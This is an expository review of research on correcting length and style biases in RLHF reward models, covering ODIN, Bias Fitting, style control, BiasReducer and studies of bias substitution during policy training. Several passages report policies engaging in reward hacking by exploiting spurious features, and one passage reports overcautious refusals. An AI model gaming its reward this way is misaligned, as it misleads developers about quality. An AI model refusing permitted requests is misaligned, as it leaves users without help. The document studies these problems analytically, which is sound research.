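The early designs train two scores together and keep only one. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, paired a reward model of 7 billion parameters with a small one of 560 million. Only their combined output has to predict the raters' choices:

Combined output = softmax(log r_main + log r_small)

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the outputs, so the technique is called a product of experts. The researchers add random noise to the small model's input, which obscures an answer's meaning but not its length. They also train the small model at a faster rate, which makes it more likely to learn simple patterns. If the small model learns the bonus that best fits the raters' preference for length, the main model gains nothing by learning it too. The researchers then discard the small model and train the policy on the main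 model's scores.

The formula doesn't guarantee this split. If each model learned half of the bonus, the combined prediction would be just as good, and the main model would still favour length.

*ODIN* (2024) makes the division explicit. It gives one language model two output layers, or heads, one for quality (Q) and one for length (L). The usual penalty applies to their sum:

−log σ(Q(chosen) + L(chosen) − Q(rejected) − L(rejected))

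A further penalty depends on how each score correlates with the number of tokens in the answer:

|corr(Q, tokens)| − corr(L, tokens)

This loss term is lowest, at −1, when the length score follows the token count perfectly and the quality score is unrelated to the token count. Developers discard the length head before training the policy. In the paper's tests, policies trained this way did better than ordinary policies whose answers were the same length.

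Later tests were less favourable to ODIN. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an ordinary reward model and with the paper's own method. The table shows how often each 7-billion-parameter model agreed with the raters.

| Reward model | Raters chose the longer answer | Raters chose the shorter answer | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
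| Ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 70.8% |
| ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| Bias Fitting | 71.2% | 67.4% | 69.0% |

ODIN narrowed the gap between the first two columns only from 21 points to 19. It had more effect when the reward model picked the best of eight answers to a prompt: the average length of the chosen answers fell from 170 tokens to 123. Cai and colleagues had also found that ODIN improved accuracy less than their response-conditioned training did. Zhao and colleagues cite the product of experts but did not test it.

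They suggest that ODIN falls short because a correlation measures only how well a straight line fits. If scores rise steeply with length at first and then level off, a straight-line correction removes only part of the relationship.

### Length terms subtracted from the score

The simplest correction needs no training. It subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length:

Corrected score = score − α × length

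If the length penalty α is 0.001 per character, an answer 500 characters longer loses an extra half point. Choosing α is hard because the relation between score and length can change as the policy learns to write differently.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) lets the slope vary with length. For each answer, the method works as follows:

1. It selects a fixed fraction of the dataset, made up of the answers closest in length.
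2. It gives each of these the weight (1 − (d/D)³)³, where d is its difference in length and D is the largest difference in the group. An answer of the same length has a weight of 1, one halfway to the edge has 0.67, and one at the edge has 0.
3. It fits a straight line to the weighted scores and reads off the score that the line predicts for the answer's length.
4. It repeats the fit with less weight on answers far from the line, so that a few odd scores don't distort it.
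5. It subtracts the predicted score from the actual one.

Suppose the elaborate bread answer scores 2.0 and the plain one 1.7, but answers of their lengths typically score 1.8 and 1.4. Subtracting these typical scores gives corrected scores of 0.2 and 0.3, so the plain answer ranks higher.

Zhao and colleagues fit the curve with a small neural network that receives only the length of an answer and predicts its score. They then continue training the reward model with the penalty

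−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |corr(r, curve(length))|

The first part keeps the scores consistent with the raters' choices, and the second makes the scores unrelated to the curve. Training alternates between the reward model and the network every eight steps, so the curve adjusts as the scores change.

In the fitted curve, scores rise in nearly a straight line up to 100 tokens, rise more slowly from 100 to 200, and show no clear trend beyond 200. This doesn't look like an inverted U. The leveling off would be expected if extra sentences add less once an answer covers the question, but the curve could also be the first part of an inverted U that falls at lengths the dataset rarely reaches. Because the curve describes a reward model's scores, it is only indirect evidence about what people like.

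In all these methods, a curve fitted to length also captures the useful content that comes with length. Raters in the dataset chose the longer answer in 58 percent of pairs, presumably sometimes because it was better. Bias Fitting made the reward model almost equally accurate whether raters had preferred the longer or the shorter answer, but overall accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and score may not be zero.

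A correction can also go too far. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested straight-line and local corrections on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs, one right and one wrong, written in varying styles. The table shows how often two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, scored the right answer higher.

| Reward model and correction | Right answer more elaborate | Right answer plainer | Overall |
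|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, straight line | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM, local regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX, none | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, straight line | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, local regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Local regression nearly removed the bias in GRM but reversed it in FsfairX, which then recognised right answers much more reliably when they were plain than when they were elaborate. Overall accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed these effects.

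A curve fitted to all prompts together can also penalise length where there was no bias. Suppose simple questions get answers of 50 and 70 words, all scoring 1, while hard questions get answers of 200 and 220 words, all scoring 2. Length makes no difference to the score within either kind of question, but the best straight line through all four points rises by 0.13 points for every 20 words. Subtracting that line from the scores puts the 70-word answer 0.13 points below the 50-word answer, though they were equal before.

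In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) applied local regression to five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among 64 answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models favoured shorter answers after the correction. The same-prompt correlation matters more for best-of-n selection, which compares answers to the same prompt.

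### Length and style adjustments in public rankings

Rankings of finished chatbots use a similar adjustment. AlpacaEval has an LLM judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction that *RainbowPO* (2024) describes as a logistic regression with three inputs. In outline,

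P(judge prefers the model) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than its opponent's. Removing the effect of that difference gives an estimate of how often the model would win if the answers were equally long.

According to *RainbowPO*, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that the LLM judge had favoured longer answers more strongly than Arena's visitors did. The adjusted ranking may still have a length bias, because the visitors favoured longer answers too.

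Chatbot Arena's operators introduced their own adjustment, called style control, in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that they added four style terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: tokens, headings, bold text or lists. The γ coefficients measure how strongly those differences affect votes. For length, the difference is relative:

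z₁ = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

The length feature is 0.33 when a 40-token answer is compared with a 20-token one, but only 0.02 when 520 tokens are compared with 500. The operators also rescale the features so that their coefficients are comparable. The regression estimates all the coefficients together, so a model that wins mainly because its answers are longer gets a lower β than it would without the style terms.

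Length had by far the largest coefficient, and Li and colleagues call the effects of formatting "second order". The length coefficient probably includes some of the value of the extra content in longer answers.

After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the latest version of GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B moved up to third.

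Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are longer and more often right, and style control could then score it too low. The correction also does not change the votes, so a reward model trained on them can still learn to favour style.

The operators have since added the number of emoji and a five-level measure of emotional tone to the method (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). They said they would soon offer this adjustment for every category of the ranking.

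### Reversed length bias in recent reward models

Developers of recent reward models have tried to remove length bias from their training data, and some of those models now seem to penalise length. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could change the length of a solution without changing its answer. They had a Llama model solve each problem 100 times, then picked one right and one wrong solution for each problem. The right solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then rewrote the right solutions to be much more verbose, averaging 477 words.

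A reward model without length bias should prefer the right solution to the wrong one equally often in both versions. The table shows how often each model preferred the right solution before and after a correction that removes a "length direction" from its internal state.

| Reward model | Concise right solution, before | Verbose right solution, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
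| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, shows an extreme form of the length bias. It could not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it scored the right solution higher 84 percent of the time when that solution was much longer.

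The four newer models show the opposite bias. They preferred an incorrect solution to a correct one in 15 to 25 percent of pairs when the correct one was concise, and in 29 to 44 percent when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues describe this as a preference for concise but incorrect answers, but all four models, even AllenAI's, still preferred the verbose correct solution in most pairs.

Some of the drop could come from mistakes in the rewritten solutions. Fein and colleagues describe checking the original solutions but not the rewrites, and the 8-billion-parameter model that expanded the solutions may have introduced errors. But removing the length direction restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models, which would be surprising if mistakes were the main cause. In the fourth, Skywork's Llama model, accuracy on verbose solutions rose by only 2 points, so mistakes may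 matter more there.

A length penalty is too strong when it makes the reward model score a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one. Scoring a concise correct solution above a verbose correct one isn't necessarily overcorrection, since people also mildly dislike padding.

The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Across RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts, the same four newer models still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47. Part of that correlation may reflect a legitimate preference for fuller answers. A single figure for length bias can mislead, since one reward model may penalise padding in mathematics and reward length elsewhere.

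### Removal of a length direction

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, from which the final layer computes the score. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that stands for length. They average the states for verbose right solutions, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length 1. If p is this direction and h is the state for a new answer, the correction is

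h_corrected = h − (p · h)p

The dot product p · h measures how far the state h points in the length direction p, and the formula subtracts that multiple of p from h. For example, if p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p · h is 2, and the corrected state is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with p is zero, so it has no component left in the length direction.

The same operation can correct a bias toward or against length. If the final layer multiplies the state h by weights w, the length direction p contributes (w · p)(p · h) to the score. This is a bonus for length in a model like DeBERTa and a penalty in the newer models. The correction removes it in both cases, whereas a fixed length penalty would make the newer models worse.

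The length correction lowered general accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1 to 69.3 percent on RewardBench 2. Fein and colleagues report that the corrected models were no worse than the originals within a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the share of chosen solutions that were correct from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The gain came entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. The other four averaged 69.4 percent before and after, so the reversed bias seems to have done little harm to their accuracy when they chose among solutions of ordinary length.

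For the general prompts in AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues did not reuse the length direction from mathematics but built new ones from the longest and shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. These directions probably capture some useful content as well as padding. Answers selected using the corrected models had an average length-adjusted win rate of 51.1 percent against those selected using the uncorrected models, a small improvement.

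The method also worked on hedging. Beginning a right answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" lowered the models' accuracy by 23 points on average, and removing a direction for uncertainty almost eliminated that drop. When a model had ranked the answers correctly, it still usually scored the direct version higher. Removing directions for an option's position in a list had mixed results.

### Why the method fails for sycophancy

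Fein and colleagues could not correct sycophancy (a preference for answers that agree with the user) in the same way. They added a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B" to questions that a reward model had answered correctly without one. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models preferred it in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, but removing a direction for agreement from a reward model makes it less likely to accept good suggestions as well as bad ones. On one set of exam questions, removing it reduced the AllenAI model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 50 to 36 percent. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, its acceptance of right suggestions fell from 83 to 37 percent, so the correction did more harm than good.

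Fein and colleagues then checked whether a direction in the internal states separates the two cases. They trained a simple classifier on the states and measured how well it distinguished the cases, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Before removing a direction | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose and concise right solutions | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
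| Agreement with a wrong user and with a right one | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

One direction accounts for most of the difference between verbose and concise solutions. Right and wrong agreement are much more alike, so there is no clear direction whose removal would affect only the harmful kind.

Correcting for length could fail in the same way on open questions, where extra words may be useful. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off is harder to measure there than in mathematics.

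### Neuron edits at scoring time

Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier in the reward model's calculations, at the level of single units, or neurons. Their method, CIRM, covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, it finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with it, positively or negatively, across 500 examples. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces the activity of those neurons with their median values. If m* stands for the medians, the comparison of two answers becomes

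r(answer 1, m*) − r(answer 2, m*)

The selected neurons then contribute the same values to both answers, whatever their length or formatting. Most of these neurons are in the model's early layers, which suggests that the model detects these features before it does much to process meaning.

CIRM avoids the trade-offs of length penalties, as Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, but mainly by changing very little. On RM-Bench, when the right answer was the plainer one, CIRM raised GRM's accuracy from 45.7 to 47.6 percent and lowered FsfairX's from 49.8 to 49.0. On RewardBench, it raised FsfairX's overall accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 3.0 for the straight-line penalty and 3.4 for local regression.

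The researchers also had the reward models label new preference pairs. CIRM reduced the share of pairs in which GRM chose the longer answer from 54.9 to 51.7 percent, but FsfairX's share barely changed, going from 63.2 to 63.4 percent. The tuning procedure had selected 1.7 percent of GRM's neurons but less than 0.1 percent of FsfairX's, which may explain the difference.

### Corrections chosen for each dataset

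Because reward models differ in their biases, a correction that helps one may harm another. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore prepares several corrections in advance and chooses among them for each new dataset. The corrections cover seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

The method first trains a small network to measure each attribute from the reward model's internal state. For length, it learns from the word counts of ordinary answers and from rewrites that lengthen or shorten an answer. It then calculates C, the direction in which the state tends to change as the attribute increases, and edits the weights w of the final layer:

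w_edited = w − λ × ((w · C) / (C · C)) × C

When λ is 1, this removes the direction's whole contribution to the score. If the final layer only multiplies the state by weights, this is the same as removing the direction from the state, as Fein and colleagues do. The two methods differ in how they find the direction and how much of it they remove. Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference pairs by more than a set amount.

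For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes twice, once by how closely the scores follow them and once by how much each edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. It applies either the top edit or a combination of several. This step uses the answers and their scores but not people's choices. With only 100 examples, it selected the same edit as it did with the full dataset 89 percent of the time.

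Liu and colleagues tested the method on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They took 1,000 pairs in which the visitor preferred the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Nobody rewrote these answers, so the test doesn't depend on what a language model treats as padding. The table shows how often five reward models agreed with the visitors. The middle column is for models that the researchers trained further on additional preference pairs, using a method called RRM.

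| Reward model | Original | Further training (RRM) | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen 1.7B | 22.9% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| GRM 3B | 36.2% | 40.3% | 43.6% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 20.3% | 27.5% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 50.7% | 48.9% | 69.6% |
| GRM 8B | 34.1% | 41.2% | 45.2% |
| Average | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |

Choosing edits for each dataset seems to contribute to the large improvement. The single edit that worked best on the original training data raised the average by 10.1 points, while choosing one edit for these pairs raised it by 15.7 and choosing several raised it by 18.0.

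However, the test can't detect overcorrection, because the shorter answer is the right choice in every pair. A program that always picked the shorter answer would score 100 percent. The original scores are also low partly because of how Liu and colleagues selected the pairs, since any reward model that favors longer answers, as the average visitor does, will do badly on votes for the shorter one.

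Suppose visitors prefer the longer answer in 60 percent of all pairs with such a difference in length. An edit that makes a reward model choose the shorter answer 18 percentage points more often, whatever the content, raises accuracy by 18 points on the 40 percent of pairs in this test. But it lowers accuracy by 18 points on the other 60 percent, so overall accuracy falls by 3.6 points. The limit on lost accuracy when choosing λ offers some protection against this, but only on the data used to choose λ.

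The choice of λ adds to the concern, because the method favours the edit that changes scores most, and a λ above 1 would reverse the model's dependence on an attribute instead of removing it. Setting λ to 1 for every attribute gave a gain of 12.6 points on the Arena pairs, compared with 15.7 for a single edit with separately chosen strengths, so some of those strengths may have been above 1.

RM-Bench-Hard, another of the paper's three benchmarks, has the same limitation, because its right answers are always plainer than its wrong ones. BiasReducer raised average accuracy there from 52.5 to 60.8 percent. Also reporting results for RM-Bench's easy pairs, where the right answer is more elaborate, would show how much of that gain came from a general preference for plain answers. The equivalent test on the Arena data would use pairs in which visitors preferred the longer answer.

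## Whether corrected reward models stay corrected under training

BiasReducer's results, like many of those for other corrections, come from answers written before the correction was applied. But developers mostly want a corrected reward model to train a policy, which will write new answers. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a correction can pass every test on existing answers and still make the trained policy worse. One way is bias substitution, in which the correction removes the reward for one surface feature and the policy exploits another.

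### The gap between testing and training

Suppose a developer has 10,000 stored answers and wants to remove a length bonus. Lamparth and colleagues describe the standard method as a projection. The developer first finds the weights that best predict the scores from all the listed features:

Score = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

The correction then subtracts the length part:

Corrected score = score − g₁ × length

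If the developer now repeats the calculation on the same 10,000 answers, the weight on length is exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged, because the developer chose g₁ to guarantee this. The test is weak evidence about the policy, which learns to write whatever scores highest after the correction rather than a random selection of the stored answers. If few of the stored answers are short, blunt and overconfident, the test hardly covers such answers, and the policy may learn to write them.

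Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by their effect on the trained policy. They compare that policy with one trained on the uncorrected scores, and check whether the correction made the answers truly better and whether it changed any other spurious feature.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
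| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

The outcome can also depend on which stored answers the developer used to estimate g₁, so a correction fitted to human ratings may succeed where one fitted to an LLM judge's ratings fails.

"Changes" here includes both increases and decreases, so a correction that made a policy slightly worse and less boastful would count as bias substitution, even though the policy had not begun to exploit boasting.

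### A worked example

Removing a length bonus can make a policy's wording more confident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, of confident wording and of correctness, but only correctness makes an answer better. In the starting policy's answers, length correlates at −0.5 with confident wording, because hedging takes words, and at 0.3 with correctness. Confident wording and correctness are uncorrelated.

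If the features follow bell curves, ideal training moves the average of each feature by

Shift = (sum over all features of correlation × points) / β

With β at 1, the confidence bonus raises the policy's confidence by 1, but the length bonus lowers it by 0.5 by encouraging longer answers, which hedge more. The net rise is 0.5. Without the length bonus, confidence rises by 1.

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Original score | Length bonus removed |
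|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Correctness | +1.3 | +1.0 |

The bonus for confidence is the same in both columns. Before it was removed, the length bonus held confidence down. It also raised correctness a little, because longer answers were more often right. A developer who looked only at the stored answers would see the weight on length drop to zero and the other two weights stay at 1.

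Image classifiers can behave similarly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which training a classifier not to use one labelled shortcut made it rely more on an unlabelled one.

### The length-penalty experiment

To see whether this happens in a language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with a Skywork reward model of 8 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer lost λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies at each setting for 600 steps, each with a different random seed. They then asked each policy 1,000 open trivia questions and had it state the probability that each answer was right. They also tested each policy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

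| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance of more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

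Calibration error is the average gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy. At λ = 8, every change in the table is statistically significant except the change in multiple-choice accuracy. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy dropped a correct answer when the user questioned it, showed no clear change.

Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think the policy shortened its answers by dropping hedges. This would reduce the penalty and also raise the reward model's score, since reward models tend to score hedged answers lower.

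This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so about four-fifths of the growing gap came from the policy getting more questions wrong. Expressing more confidence doesn't by itself make a model's trivia answers wrong, and those answers are short anyway. The penalty may have damaged the policy's open answers in a way that has little to do with confidence. Lamparth and colleagues think it unlikely that the policy refused more questions, but they did not measure this. They also did not check whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in the new answers. The result meets their definition of bias substitution, which doesn't require the change in confidence to have caused the loss of quality.

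The penalty was also very large. An answer with 100 extra tokens would have to score 8 points higher to offset the penalty, which corresponds to a 99.97 percent preference if the reward model's scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale. Yet there was little length bias to correct, since training without a penalty made answers only 12 tokens longer. A penalty of λ = 4 would have been enough for a developer who wanted only to cancel that drift. At that strength, length returned roughly to where it had started, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance.

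The four runs at λ = 8 seem to have differed widely. The 95 percent confidence interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29 to 52 percent, whereas sampling 1,000 questions would by itself give a margin of about 3 points either way. The experiment shows that a heavy length penalty can do harm that multiple-choice tests miss. It is much weaker evidence about gentle corrections, larger policies or other reward models.

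An earlier study by Miao and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, provides some support. It applied the same kind of penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models' answers still got worse late in training, this time through overcautious refusals. Miao and colleagues showed this only with examples, and didn't measure refusals against a policy trained without the penalty.

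### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

The proof keeps the stored answers, the reward model and the correction the same, and changes only the starting policy. Every test score stays the same too, because none depends on the starting policy. The remaining step is to find starting policies for which the same correction turns out differently. The worked example above is one, and the table adds three more. It follows the construction in the proof, with one sign reversed so that confidence rises.

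| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The changes are differences in results between training on the corrected score and training on the original. Removing the length bonus helps if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be wrong, and hurts if they tend to be right. The stored answers can't be used to tell which, because the starting policy didn't generate them.

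Lamparth and colleagues point out an important exception to the proof. If the stored answers come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each answer by e^(score/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. This works badly when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes, which are often the worrying ones.

Ordinary benchmarks are still useful, even though the proof shows that a good score can't guarantee a good policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which another team trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results under PPO. Other things being equal, a developer should still choose the more accurate reward model.

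### Tests that would be enough

A companion result states what is sufficient: measure the true quality and the spurious features of the answers that the policies write after training with and without the correction. This is close to true by definition, since those measurements are how Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes. It is more useful as a guide to testing. Their recommendations amount to the following:

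1. Use the corrected and uncorrected reward models for best-of-n selection or a short training run.
2. Compare the quality of the resulting answers, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.
3. Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, whichever feature the correction targets.
4. Repeat the test with a starting policy from a different model family.
5. Report how widely the reward model's scores spread before and after the correction, because a change in spread acts like a change in β.
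6. If quality falls, try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them beats the uncorrected reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removes something useful.

The second step is the hardest, because most requests have no equivalent of trivia accuracy.

The third step works only if someone has thought of the right features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a clean result means only "no substitution within the measured panel." Automated searches could add features to that panel. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes biases from sampled answers, so that developers can look for problems before training a policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it examined the same Skywork reward model that they used, and found 10 features out of 17 candidates that the reward model favoured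 and an LLM judge disfavoured. These features included an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to check for.

Sycophancy is on the recommended list partly because it is linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that an LLM judge marked as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage sycophancy, though it didn't clearly do so in their training runs. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same posts, the verdict had no reliable link with length.

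### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training. None reported everything needed to establish a clean success.

| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other features went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| Effect of the correction on the policy's quality not isolated or not measured | 13 |

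The group of 12 includes the product of experts, ODIN, Bias Fitting, response-conditioned training and the paired rewrites of Kim and colleagues. These corrections may well have succeeded. Their developers showed better policies but didn't check whether those policies had also become more confident or more flattering. None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's answers.

Some of the 13 had little chance of qualifying. HelpSteer, for example, didn't compare a corrected reward model with an uncorrected one. The review shows that the evidence is missing, not that most corrections fail.

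The five failures include uniform length balancing, which also made reward models less accurate, and a version of DPO with a length penalty. In one setting, that penalty lowered the policy's win rate from about 56 to 45 percent. The method's developers called the difference statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither group accounted for variation between runs.

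The other two failures come from a re-test of local regression and of Fein and colleagues' method, which removes the length direction. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, before and after each correction. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate of the answers chosen after correction against those chosen before, for general prompts from AlpacaEval.

| Reward model | Local regression | Length direction removed |
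|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Both corrections made the AllenAI model's choices worse. Local regression left four of the five models favouring shorter answers on general prompts, but it left all five favouring longer answers on mathematics problems, where the AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

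Most of these effects are small, and the re-test didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, so it can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection either. It used local regression only at its default strength, and it selected answers without training a policy. The developers of local regression did train policies, and those trained with corrected scores had length-adjusted win rates about 7 to 9.5 points higher. The re-test isn't an independent replication, since Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers and several averages match those reported earlier. To their credit, they report that their own method had the largest fall in win rate.

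### Later experiments

No independent group seems to have repeated the length-penalty experiment, but two later papers are relevant. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested a length correction at four strengths while training a policy on mathematics. The reward model favoured short answers, and without a correction the policy's answers became 35.2 percent shorter. With progressively stronger corrections, the change in length was −4.2, +12.8 and, at full strength, +33.6 percent. A full correction should have removed any incentive to change length, but the policy exploited whatever link between reward and length remained, whether it favoured shorter or longer answers. This supports the warning about testing corrections under training, though the remaining bias was still about length.

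*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) comes closer to showing bias substitution. Its method looks for behaviours that a policy is exploiting during training and adds a penalty for each. To see whether better data would work instead, the researchers collected answers that showed these behaviours, paired them with preferred answers to the same prompts, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy on it. As with the original reward model, the policy's scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising, but the policy exploited mostly different behaviours.

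The researchers conclude that a policy will probably learn to exploit new weaknesses after developers correct the known ones, so developers have to keep looking for weaknesses during training. Two policies trained against the same reward model may exploit different weaknesses by chance, so repeated runs against the original reward model would help show how much of the difference came from the correction.
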